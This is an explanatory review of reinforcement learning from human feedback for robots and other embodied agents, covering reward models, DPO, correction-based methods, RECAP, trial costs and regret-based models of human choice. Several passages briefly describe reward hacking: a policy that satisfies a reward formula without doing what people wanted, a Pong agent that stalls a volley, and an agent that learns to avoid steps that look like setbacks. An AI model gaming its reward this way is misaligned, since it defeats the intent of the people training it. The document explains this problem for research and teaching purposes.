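# Limits of reinforcement learning from human feedback in embodied AI, and ways to divide the alignment task

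## How reinforcement learning from human feedback works, and what an embodied agent is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI systems on tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot easily write down a rule for it. People compare pairs of attempts and choose the better one in each. Engineers fit a scoring function, the reward model, to those choices, then train the system to behave in ways that score well. RLHF became the standard way to align large language models, the systems behind chatbots, with what their users want. It has had much less effect on embodied agents, which sense and act through a physical or simulated body, such as robot arms, humanoids and cars.

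*Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a small, ordinary case of misalignment in such an agent. A robot arm has learned to pick up a bag of chips by imitating a varied group of human operators. It gets the bag off the table, but often by squeezing the middle, which can crush the chips. Its user wants it to hold the bag by the edges.

A robot's policy is the function that maps what it observes to what it does next. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error: the agent acts, a reward function returns a number, and a training algorithm makes the actions that led to high numbers more likely. An engineer ordinarily writes the reward function, which is awkward for the chip bag. A bonus for lifting the bag is easy to write, but both grasps would receive it. A penalty for crushing the chips would have to be a formula over camera pixels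 and motor readings. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) describe the same problem for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, where a simple formula that roughly captures the intention will often produce behaviour that satisfies the formula without doing what the person wanted. This failure is usually called reward hacking.

Showing a robot the right grasp sometimes works, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists several problems with inferring a goal from demonstrations. Someone has to be able to give a good demonstration, the learner struggles to outperform its teacher, and people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. With preference feedback, a user who could never steer a robot arm can still choose the better of two videos.

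### Fitting a reward model to choices

The robot attempts the task several times. Each attempt produces a trajectory, the sequence of the robot's observations and actions. The user watches two trajectories and picks the one they prefer. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons instead of scores because they found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

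Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. If $R(y)$ is the return of trajectory $y$, meaning the sum of the rewards that the reward model assigns to its steps, then the probability that a person chooses $y_1$ over $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{R(y_1)}}{e^{R(y_1)}+e^{R(y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(y_1)-R(y_2))}}$$

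The log-odds of the choice equal the difference in returns. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

If the reward model gives the edge grasp a return of 3 and the squeeze a return of 2, the predicted chance that the user picks the edge grasp is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%. The prediction depends only on the gap between the returns, so returns of 103 and 102 also give 73%. Multiplying the original returns by ten widens the gap to 10 and raises the prediction to above 99.9%.

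Training the reward model means adjusting its parameters until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. Write $y_w$ for the trajectory a person chose, $y_l$ for the one that lost, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ for the logistic function. The loss to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(R(y_w)-R(y_l)\big)\right]$$

where the average runs over all the comparisons. If the user picks the edge grasp, this comparison contributes $-\log 0.73 = 0.31$ to the loss, and training widens the gap a little. If the user picks the squeeze, it contributes 1.31, and training pulls the gap in the other direction about 2.7 times as hard. Over many comparisons in which users favour the edges 73% of the time, the pulls balance at a gap of exactly 1.

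People also misclick, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This lowers the 73% to 71% and caps predictions at 95%. Their reward model scores every time step and the formula adds up the scores, so a judgement of a whole clip can end up attached to particular moments in it (for the chip bag, ideally the moment when the gripper closes). Reward models for language usually give one score to a complete answer.

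### Training a policy against the reward model

Once the reward model exists, the person no longer has to watch every attempt. The policy acts, the reward model scores the result, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy. For language models the usual algorithm has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO). A language model's attempts require only computation, whereas a robot's take up time and hardware.

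The reward model is only a fitted approximation, and its fit is good only for behaviour like the behaviour people compared. So the standard objective includes a penalty for straying from the starting policy. Let $x$ be the situation the agent starts in, which is a prompt for a language model or the view of the table for a robot. In the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give, the policy $\pi$ should solve

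$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(y\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting policy. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the new policy's outputs. It is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as the new policy favours outputs that were rare under the starting policy. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the divergence is penalised. According to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the term keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

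This objective has an exact solution, in which each behaviour's old probability is multiplied by $e^{R/\beta}$ and the results are rescaled to sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a robot starts by holding the bag by its edges in 40% of attempts and squeezing it in the other 60%, with returns of 3 and 2 as before. The best policy takes the edges 64% of the time with $\beta = 1$, 83% with $\beta = 0.5$, and 97% with $\beta = 0.25$. With no penalty it would take the edges every time, but it would also always choose a strange motion if the reward model mistakenly rated that motion highest. The formula also implies that if the starting policy never tries a grasp, the best policy will never use it for any $\beta$ above zero.

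### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the exact solution makes the separate reward model unnecessary. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), begins by solving the last formula for the reward:

$$R(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The troublesome part is $Z(x)$, a sum over everything the agent could possibly do, which is far too expensive to compute. But Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two returns, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both trajectories as long as they start from the same $x$. It cancels. What remains is a loss that involves the policy alone:

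$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Minimising the DPO loss raises the probability of the chosen behaviour and lowers that of the rejected one, with the largest updates on pairs the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make a language model degenerate. Both methods give the same answer for the chip bag. If users favour the edges 73% of the time and $\beta = 0.5$, the DPO loss is lowest for a policy that takes the edges in 83% of attempts.

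DPO matched or outperformed PPO-based RLHF in tests on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. It is attractive for robotics because the policy makes no new attempts during optimisation, so training needs neither a simulator nor days of practice on a robot. However, the two attempts in each pair must start from the same situation, or $Z(x)$ will not cancel. Tian and colleagues met this condition by pairing action sequences that the policy proposed from the same initial camera view.

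They also ran DPO on a real arm, using 100 hand-labelled rankings per task. The user then graded the arm's behaviour in 15 random arrangements of the scene. The share of good behaviour rose from 0.2 to 0.7 both for picking up a cup by its handle and for placing a fork in a bowl, and from 0.4 to 0.6 for the chip bag. The bag's improvement is about three more good grasps out of 15, which is weak evidence by itself. The larger gains for the cup and fork are better evidence that the method can work on hardware.

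### From simulated robots to language models

Kaufmann and colleagues trace RLHF to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011. Most later papers cite the 2017 work of Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, who scaled the idea up to deep neural networks using simulated robots and Atari video games rather than language.

Their system ran three processes at once. A policy acted in the simulator and learned from the current reward model, people compared pairs of clips of the policy's recent behaviour, and the reward model kept retraining on all the answers so far. The clips lasted one to two seconds, and a typical comparison took three to five seconds. The system fitted several reward models to different samples of the data and sent people the pairs on which those models' predictions differed most, although this selection method made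 performance worse on some tasks.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a four-legged body walk, training on 700 human comparisons per task worked nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward function. The human-feedback results on these tasks come from one run each. On the walking task, human comparisons worked better than synthetic ones generated from the true reward, apparently because people were told to favour clips in which the body stood upright. Results were more mixed on the seven Atari games, which used 5,500 comparisons each. The agent matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some games and learned substantially on most, but with human feedback it never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch.

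Those tasks already had reward functions, so the researchers could measure success. The more interesting demonstrations had no reward function. In under an hour, the researchers used 900 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright each time. They used another 800 to teach a two-legged runner to move forward on one leg. Across the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments.

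These agents started from random behaviour, which there was no reason to preserve, so the objective had no penalty for moving away from it. Instead, the researchers guarded against flaws in the reward model by collecting new comparisons throughout training. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so it repeated the same volley endlessly.

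Researchers introduced the KL penalty when they applied the method to pretrained language models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) started with GPT-2, which already wrote fluent text, and added the penalty partly to preserve that fluency. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to change the style of its writing, and people preferred the result to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarisation took 60,000 comparisons and worked less well. The model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, possibly because labellers used copying as a quick check for accuracy.

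Stiennon and colleagues responded by training and monitoring their labellers much more closely. Using roughly 65,000 comparisons, they trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose summaries people preferred to the human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated human summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then applied the method to general instructions, with 40 contractors writing demonstrations and ranking answers. The labellers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Most people now use "RLHF" to mean the sequence in that paper: imitate demonstrations, fit a reward model, then optimise with PPO.

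### Embodied agents today

Robots now have pretrained models too, so the language-model version of the pipeline is the natural one to try on them. The main kind is the vision-language-action model (VLA), a term that *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces to a system named RT-2. A VLA starts as a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and outputs text, and is then trained further to output robot actions. In symbols, it is a policy $\pi(A\mid o)$. The observation $o$ contains camera images, an instruction such as "pick up the chips", and the positions of the robot's joints. The output $A$ is usually a chunk, which is a short run of consecutive actions. Using chunks reduces how much small errors compound from step to step, and it helps a model that computes only a few times a second to control an arm that needs tens of commands a second.

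*OpenVLA* (2024) describes a widely used open VLA with 7 billion parameters. A visual encoder turns each image into a list of vectors, one per patch. A small network, the projector, converts those vectors into the form a language model takes words in. The language model then outputs the action as a series of discrete tokens, much as it would text. Many newer VLAs replace this last stage with a module that generates smooth, continuous motions.

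All of these models become competent robot controllers through imitation learning. People operate robots by remote control, the system records the camera images and the operators' actions, and training makes the policy reproduce the operator's action for each observation. OpenVLA learned from 970,000 such demonstrations, and π0, a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, learned from about 10,000 hours of demonstrations. Smaller policies can omit the language component. The chip-bag robot of Tian and colleagues runs a Diffusion Policy, which generates motions by gradually removing noise from random ones. This policy learned from 100 demonstrations per task.

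Imitation explains the crushed chips quite well. The demonstrations contained several ways of grasping the bag, and the policy learned all of them, but nothing in its training showed which one this user would want. Rafailov and colleagues describe the same problem in language models, using the example of a coding assistant that should understand common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, without making them as often as human programmers do.

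The next stage improves the policy on the particular robot and task. Kadam and Parsa report that the default is still further imitation, using demonstrations from the target robot, but that reinforcement learning from a robot's own deployment has recently become practical at scale. Their main example is RECAP, which Physical Intelligence (2025), in *π∗0.6*, used on a VLA that folds laundry, assembles boxes and makes espresso. The robot attempts a task many times, and experts correct it when it goes wrong. A second network, the value function, estimates how well an attempt is going, which gives each action an "advantage", or how much better it turned out than expected. The policy then trains with the advantage as an extra input, so that operators can later request high-advantage actions. On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks completed in a given time and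 roughly halved the failure rate. *Physical AI* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the policy changes only between batches of trials, so engineers can check each new version on the robot before continuing.

Reinforcement learning now improves real robots. But RECAP learns from the outcomes of attempts and from experts' corrections, not from comparisons between trajectories, and its main results are for speed and success rate. A bag of chips that arrives crushed still counts as a success unless someone has decided in advance to count it as a failure.

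### What the pipeline assumes

Comparisons are supposed to supply what such measures leave out, and for this the pipeline relies on several assumptions. It assumes that the robot can run enough trials to learn from, that the user's choice between two videos reveals the reward the user has in mind, and that a single number can represent everything the user cares about in a grasp. It also assumes that people agree with one another and that each person's preferences stay the same, although Lambert observes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that human preferences drift constantly. Finally, it assumes that the reward model learns the features that drove the choices, such as where the gripper touches the bag, and ignores the colour of the table, and that the model's scores stay accurate after a policy has begun to optimise against them.

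## Why physical trials make the pipeline expensive

RLHF needs many attempts for people to compare. A language model can produce these easily, because its output is text that people can judge directly. A robot policy outputs motor commands, and nobody can tell from a list of joint positions whether the robot will break the chips in a bag. The same commands can also produce different results if the bag slips or lies a centimetre further left. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that robotics therefore cannot gather feedback the way language model developers do. Someone has to run the commands on a robot and record what happens before people can compare the attempts, and Tian et al. see no universal substitute for that step.

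Tian and colleagues, who aligned the chip-bag robot in 2024, report that collecting 200 preference rankings for a single task took about a day. Judging probably took up little of that time. Christiano and colleagues measured three to five seconds per comparison for short simulated clips, and at that speed 200 comparisons take under 20 minutes. Robot videos are longer, but even if each comparison took several times as long, most of the day would be left for running the robot and preparing the scene. At 200 a day, the roughly 65,000 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues used for summarisation would take 325 days.

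### Resets, matched starts and damage

After each attempt, someone has to reset the robot's surroundings, which can be difficult or tedious, as Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) point out in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A chatbot needs only the same prompt to try again. Some physical tasks can't be undone, so the robot needs new materials for each attempt, such as another potato after it has peeled one.

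Comparing two attempts requires a stricter reset, because both should start from the same situation. If the bag lay closer to the gripper in one video, the user may prefer that video for reasons unrelated to the grasp. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy describe this problem in RoboArena, a benchmark whose evaluators run policies on real robots at several sites and judge the results. The evaluators accept similar rather than identical starts, but matching them, keeping each policy safe to run and resetting the scene still limit how fast the benchmark can gather data.

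Trials can also do damage. Reinforcement learning depends on exploration, which means trying actions that the policy does not yet favour. A language model that explores badly during training produces a bad sentence, but unsafe exploration by a robot can cause unstable contact, stress the hardware or end in irreversible failure, according to *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026). In one of the paper's tasks, a robot arm has to ring a desk bell by pressing it from above, since a push from the side can tip it over. A policy trained without human preferences hurried towards contact and often moved sideways close to the bell.

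### Why PPO needs so many trials

PPO, the usual algorithm for language models, is on-policy: it improves a policy using that policy's own recent attempts. Once the policy has changed, the old attempts no longer show how it behaves. PPO can reuse them for a short while by tracking the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(a\mid o)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a\mid o)}$$

for each recorded action $a$ and observation $o$. A typical setting lets the ratio move between 0.8 and 1.2. Once squeezing the bag has become only 80% as probable as it was, a recorded squeeze stops pushing the policy any further, and the robot has to make new attempts.

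At that rate, cutting squeezes from 60% of attempts to under 5% takes about 12 rounds. Suppose each round uses 300 attempts and each attempt takes a minute, including the reset. The robot would then need 60 hours to learn one choice between two grasps, and folding a shirt involves a long sequence of choices.

PPO is also hard to use with many VLAs because it needs the probability of each action. These models generate motions by flow matching, which gradually turns random noise into a smooth movement and gives no convenient formula for that probability. *π∗0.6* gives this as a reason why methods like PPO are hard to scale to these models. *SOP* (2026), which describes a training system from the robot company AgiBot, notes that on-policy methods have shown high variance and instability in real-world manipulation.

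The reward model needs fresh trials too, because people have to keep annotating as the policy changes, as Abramson and colleagues observe.

Some researchers reduce the number of labels by using them to train the robot's representation of the scene or by asking people about one named aspect of behaviour at a time. Others leave the policy unchanged and choose among its proposed actions at run time. The methods below instead change where the trials happen or what people have to do during them.

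### Moving the trials into a simulator

In a simulator, a reset takes one command, many copies can run at once, and nobody has to replace a crushed bag. But simulation is less realistic. Tian and colleagues consider accurate simulators impractical for many real tasks, particularly those with objects that change shape, as a bag of chips does. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* that policies trained in simulation often fail on real robots.

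This objection doesn't apply when the simulated world is itself the goal. In 2022, Abramson and colleagues at DeepMind showed how far RLHF could then go in that setting. They trained an agent that moved around a simulated 3D house, handled objects and answered questions. It first learned by imitating people who played the same role. People then gave it instructions in five-minute episodes, and raters watched the recordings.

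Raters clicked on moments when the agent made progress or a mistake, about 14 times per episode. The researchers did not ask them to compare episodes, because each had its own room layout, conversation and tasks, so a preference between two of them would have meant little. In total, raters left 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes, or about 30,000 hours of play.

To learn from these marks, the researchers adapted the Bradley–Terry model so that it compares an episode with itself. Let $U(x_{\le t})$ be the learned score of everything that has happened up to time $t$. If a rater marks progress between times $t$ and $t'$, the model treats this as a preference for the later point, with probability

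$$P(t' \succ t) = \sigma\big(U(x_{\le t'}) - U(x_{\le t})\big)$$

Marking a mistake reverses the preference. The reward at each step is the change in $U$, so the agent gains reward when it picks up the right fruit and loses reward when it picks up the wrong one. This method does not require a second episode with a matching start.

Reinforcement learning itself still needed resets, and the simulator was essential for these. It rebuilt the starting room of a recorded episode and replayed the person's instructions while the agent acted freely. The recording could not respond to the agent's questions, so the agent could not learn much about back-and-forth conversation this way.

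In live tests the trained agent succeeded 89% of the time, or 93% of the human rate. On a scripted test of placing one object next to another, it succeeded about twice as often as the agent trained by imitation alone. For tower building, the team retrained the agent after collecting 55,000 episodes and again after another 66,000, and the second version scored better than people did. These are strong results for RLHF in an embodied agent, but no robotics laboratory could collect 121,000 physical episodes to improve one skill. Raters' marks also have a weakness that more data might not fix. Raters tend to judge what just happened, so an agent may learn to avoid a step that looks like a setback even when the task requires it.

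### Training on pairs of recorded actions

Offline training methods such as DPO use a fixed set of recordings. The policy cannot discover a grasp that is missing from them, and it gets no feedback on mistakes that appear only after training has changed it.

The pairs are also hard to collect, because a robot's first action changes the scene. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, tested a way round this. They created the rejected half of each pair by adding random noise to the policy's own actions, then trained OpenVLA on the pairs with DPO. Average success on four simulated tasks fell from 40.5% to 37%. The researchers attribute the drop to the artificial errors, which gave the policy no experience of the mistakes robots really make. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using artificial failures than against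 DPO, which did better in the chip-bag experiments using behaviour the robot had actually produced.

### Treating corrections as preferences

A person supervising a robot can take over when it is about to fail. This protects the equipment and shows that the person preferred something other than what the robot was doing. If a supervisor has to be there anyway, collecting this preference requires no separate labelling session.

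Xia and colleagues built a training method on this idea. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization*, the version published at NeurIPS 2025, calls it Action Preference Optimization (APO). It needs no pairs. The person's corrections count as good actions, and the robot's last ten actions before each takeover count as bad. For an action $a$ after observation $o$, let $r$ be the log of how much more probable the action has become since training began:

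$$r = \log\frac{\pi(a\mid o)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid o)}, \qquad v = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma(r - z_0) & \text{if the action is good}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma(z_0 - r) & \text{if it is bad}\end{cases}$$

Training maximises the average of $v$, which makes good actions more probable and bad ones less so. The baseline $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the new policy and the starting one, which measures how far the policy has drifted overall.

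Two of OpenVLA's action tokens can stand for almost the same movement, but the training loss does not account for that similarity. APO therefore decodes the tokens and uses the distance between the policy's movement and the recorded one to set the weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$. It gives more weight to good actions that the policy is far from and to bad actions that it is still close to.

With 50 intervention trajectories per simulated task, APO raised average success from 40.5% to 48%. Without the special weights, it reached 43.5%, and imitating the mixture of corrections and demonstrations gave 39%. On a real arm fitting a square piece onto a peg, 20 intervention trajectories raised success from 65% to 85%. That is only four more successes in 20 trials, but success also rose by 20 to 30 percentage points when the researchers moved the peg, changed the tablecloth or used a peg of another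 colour.

The ten-action rule is a guess about where a mistake began, and a supervisor may never correct behaviour that is undesirable but doesn't make the task fail. If the robot squeezes the bag of chips but still lifts it successfully, the supervisor will step in only if they care enough about the chips.

Mo and colleagues use interventions while reinforcement learning is running on the robot. At each takeover, their system stores the person's action $a_p$ and the action $a_w$ that the policy had proposed at the same moment. The two starts match exactly, because the robot never executes the rejected action. Training then adds a term that pulls the policy's current action $a$ towards the person's and away from the rejected one:

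$$\beta(s)\,\big(\lVert a-a_p\rVert - \lVert a-a_w\rVert\big)$$

The gate $\beta(s)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the situation $s$. It is large where the system estimates that the person's action still leads to better results than the policy's own. Training pushes it towards zero in situations where nobody intervened. Ordinary reinforcement learning continues at the same time, with a reward of 1 for completing the task.

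The finished policies rang the bell in 100% of attempts, pushed a ball to its target in 70% and moved a sand bag in 68%. The best competing method for each task reached 100%, 46% and 66%, so only the ball task shows a clear advantage in success rate. In an ablation that removed the reinforcement learning objective and trained on preferences alone, success at ringing the bell fell to 34%. The corrections helped the robot learn from its task reward but could not replace it.

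Another difficulty is that attempts rescued by a person end in success, so reinforcement learning gives some of the credit to the mistakes that made the rescue necessary. Liu and colleagues find the stretch before each takeover where estimated progress fell, and lower the value of the actions in it. Across five tasks on a real arm, average success rose from 58% with the existing method to 82.5%, after about an hour of training per task. The method's preference pairs need no labelling, but a person still controlled the robot for 32.3% of the training steps, down from 47.1%.

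### RECAP: success labels instead of comparisons

RECAP, the method behind the π∗0.6 policy, relies on a general reward for finishing a task quickly. Every step costs 1, success ends the attempt at no further cost, and failure brings a large penalty $C_{\mathrm{fail}}$:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the attempt ends in success at } t\\ -C_{\mathrm{fail}} & \text{if it ends in failure at } t\\ -1 & \text{at every other step}\end{cases}$$

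*π∗0.6* sets out the procedure as follows:

1. Engineers train a value function and a VLA on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. The VLA receives an extra line of text that marks each action's advantage as positive or negative.
2. They fine-tune the VLA on demonstrations of the target task, all marked positive, to get a policy good enough to practise with.
3. Robots attempt the task, and people label each attempt a success or a failure. In some attempts an expert watches and takes over to correct mistakes.
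4. The value function trains on all the data for the task so far. For an attempt that is going well, it learns to predict minus the number of steps left.
5. The system estimates the advantage of each recorded action and marks it positive if it exceeds a threshold for the task. Expert corrections always count as positive.
6. The VLA trains again on everything, good and bad, starting from the general pretrained model so that errors do not build up over the rounds. On the robot, it then always receives the "positive" marker.

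Engineers repeat steps 3 to 6 as often as they need to. The advantage over a stretch of $N$ steps is

$$A = \sum_{i=t}^{t+N-1} r_i + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Suppose a robot is folding a shirt and the value function predicts 200 more steps. Fifty steps later it predicts 120. The advantage is $-50-120+200=30$, so the robot is 30 steps ahead of the first prediction. If it had crumpled the shirt and still had 190 steps to go, the advantage would be $-40$.

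This arrangement saves trials because old data stays useful. A clumsy fold from an earlier policy is still a valid example of a fold with negative advantage. The method also never needs the probability of an action, which removes the difficulty with flow matching. *π∗0.6* reports that in a test on folding T-shirts and shorts, a version of PPO trained on the same recordings performed far worse than RECAP. The researchers had to limit PPO to very small policy changes to keep it stable. The comparison shows that PPO makes poor use of recorded data, but it does not test what PPO could achieve with unlimited fresh trials.

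Training still required many physical attempts. T-shirt folding used 300 in each of two rounds, and completed folds per hour rose by 50%. Box assembly used 960 per round, 360 of them with expert interventions. At five to ten minutes an attempt, that is 80 to 160 hours of robot time per round. Box assembly speed fell after the first round and then doubled in the second. The final policies succeeded in over 90% of attempts on every task except folding varied laundry, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

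In one RECAP experiment, a folded T-shirt counted as a success only if its collar was centred and facing up, and each attempt started with the shirt in a position that usually led the earlier policy to fail. After two rounds of 600 attempts with no expert corrections, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. RECAP can therefore satisfy a preference that someone can state in advance as a pass-or-fail rule, but it cannot learn which of two passing folds a user likes better. Its reward also favours speed, so the faster of two successful grasps scores better even if it is rougher.

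People still have to label attempts, correct them and reset the scene. The value function may not always be worth including. *SOP* describes a fleet of ten two-armed robots that continuously sent their experience to a shared policy and received updates. The researchers ran the system once with RECAP and once with plain imitation of human corrections. After three hours, imitation outperformed RECAP, with success rates of 94% to 98% on restocking shelves, folding laundry and assembling boxes. The gap was widest for restocking, where the value function had to cover hundreds of different objects.

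Using more robots shortened the wait but did not reduce the number of trials. Four robots reached 80% success in 72 minutes, compared with 174 minutes for one, but they used 287 robot-minutes in total. The system's published speeds also exclude the time people spent resetting the scene.

### Preference training on a real arm

In *How to Peel with a Knife*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) report training a physical robot arm on preferences without running new trials during optimisation. The arm peels fruit and vegetables with an ordinary knife. A peel can be too thick, uneven or broken, and no simple formula measures its quality.

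The arm first learned from 50 to 200 demonstrations for each kind of produce, using two cameras and a force sensor. One expert then scored recordings, giving each half-second of peeling one of six thickness labels and each whole stroke a score from 0 to 9 for overall appearance. A fixed table turned the labels into rewards, and a small reward model learned to predict them. The model ranked pairs of unseen strokes in the same order as the expert over 90% of the time.

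The researchers then froze the original policy and trained a small second network, the residual policy, to add corrections that bring its actions closer to the demonstrator's. They weighted each recorded step in proportion to $e^{\beta r_t}$, where $r_t$ is the step's reward, so the steps with the highest rewards had the most influence. The exact solution of the RLHF objective contains the same kind of exponential weight, but here it applies only to existing recordings, so the robot cannot learn a stroke that no demonstrator made.

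| | Success before | Success after | Mean score before | Mean score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apples | 60% | 100% | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| Potatoes | 80% | 100% | 5.9 | 7.3 |

Each success rate comes from five trials, so the improvement is two more successful apple trials and one more successful potato trial. The confidence intervals overlap. The rise in the apple score is better evidence that the peels improved, and the ablations suggest which parts of the design mattered. With thickness labels alone, success was 40% on apples and 60% on potatoes. With only the overall score, it was 0% on apples and 60% on potatoes. Giving one reward per stroke instead of one per step resulted in 40% on apples and 0% on potatoes. Updating the original policy directly, without the residual network, resulted in 0% on apples and 40% on potatoes.

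Preference training was practical here because the expert labelled demonstrations that the robot needed anyway, and each stroke yielded dozens of labels instead of only part of one comparison. The residual network also had little to learn, because the frozen policy could already keep the knife on the skin. But Lin and colleagues had to set the reward tables and weights by hand for each kind of produce, and the result reflects one expert's idea of a good peel.

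DeepMind's simulated agent had very different resources, with millions of labels and a house that a computer could rebuild at will. But it also began with a competent policy learned by imitation and got many labels from each attempt. Neither project asked anyone to choose between two separate attempts.

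## What a choice between two robot trajectories reveals

When a person chooses between clips of two robot attempts, RLHF treats the preferred attempt as the one that probably collected more reward. This assumes that people judge a clip by the reward collected in it and that they saw what mattered.

### Return and regret

Suppose two robots each start 5 steps from a goal and receive a reward of −1 for each step. People compare a video clip of each robot taking 3 steps. The first robot heads for the goal and ends 2 steps away, while the second goes the wrong way and ends 8 steps away. Both clips have a return of −3, so the usual formula predicts that people will pick each one half the time, but almost everyone would pick the first.

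Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed a model that predicts this choice. It scores a clip by its regret, which is how far the behaviour fell short of the best behaviour available from the same start. Let $V^*(s)$ be the total reward that the best possible behaviour would collect from situation $s$ onwards. If actions have predictable results, a clip $y$ that starts at $s_0$, ends at $s_T$ and has return $R(y)$ has

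$$\mathrm{regret}(y) = V^*(s_0) - \big(R(y) + V^*(s_T)\big)$$

In the example, $V^*$ is −5 at the start, −2 where the first robot ends and −8 where the second ends. The first robot's regret is $-5-(-3-2)=0$, and the second's is $-5-(-3-8)=6$. The probability of choosing $y_1$ then depends on regrets instead of returns:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(\mathrm{regret}(y_2) - \mathrm{regret}(y_1)\big)$$

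This gives the first video a 99.8% chance of being chosen.

The two models agree when both clips start in the same situation and run until the task is over, because nothing is left to gain or lose afterwards. Videos of complete attempts at picking up a bag of chips nearly meet these conditions, but the one- to two-second clips that Christiano and colleagues used do not.

A bad decision can bring a high return through luck. Suppose a robot throws the bag across the kitchen and it happens to land on the right shelf. The general form of the regret model still scores the throw badly, because it compares each action with the best action available at that moment, whatever happened next. A person might judge either the decision or the outcome, and Knox and colleagues suspect that training and the wording of the question affect which one the person judges.

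Researchers tested the two models on people's choices about a simulated delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. Participants first learned the dollar value of each outcome, including $50 for reaching the destination and −$50 for hitting a sheep. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 participants. Random guessing gives a prediction loss of 0.69. The return model had a loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, which correspond to typical probabilities of 54% and 57% for the choices people made. The regret model fits better, but neither model predicts individual choices well.

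When training sets were small, reward functions fitted with the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those fitted with the return model, but with large sets both models led to near-optimal driving. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to improve the return model's performance, and without that batch its policies did worse than driving at random. These results come from a grid world in which people knew the true rewards, so they are only indirect evidence about how people judge videos of a robot arm.

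### When regret is read as reward

Most RLHF systems assume that people choose by return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people actually choose by regret, the fitted "reward" is an estimate of the optimal advantage, which is the regret of a single action with its sign reversed. In the example, a step towards the goal scores 0 and a step away scores −2, because the robot wastes one step and needs another to undo it.

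Training on the exact advantage as if it were reward leaves the best policy unchanged, because the best action in every situation scores 0 and everything else scores less. The robot can also learn faster, since it no longer has to wait until the end of the task to find out whether a step was good. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may be why RLHF works as well as it does with a poor model of human choice.

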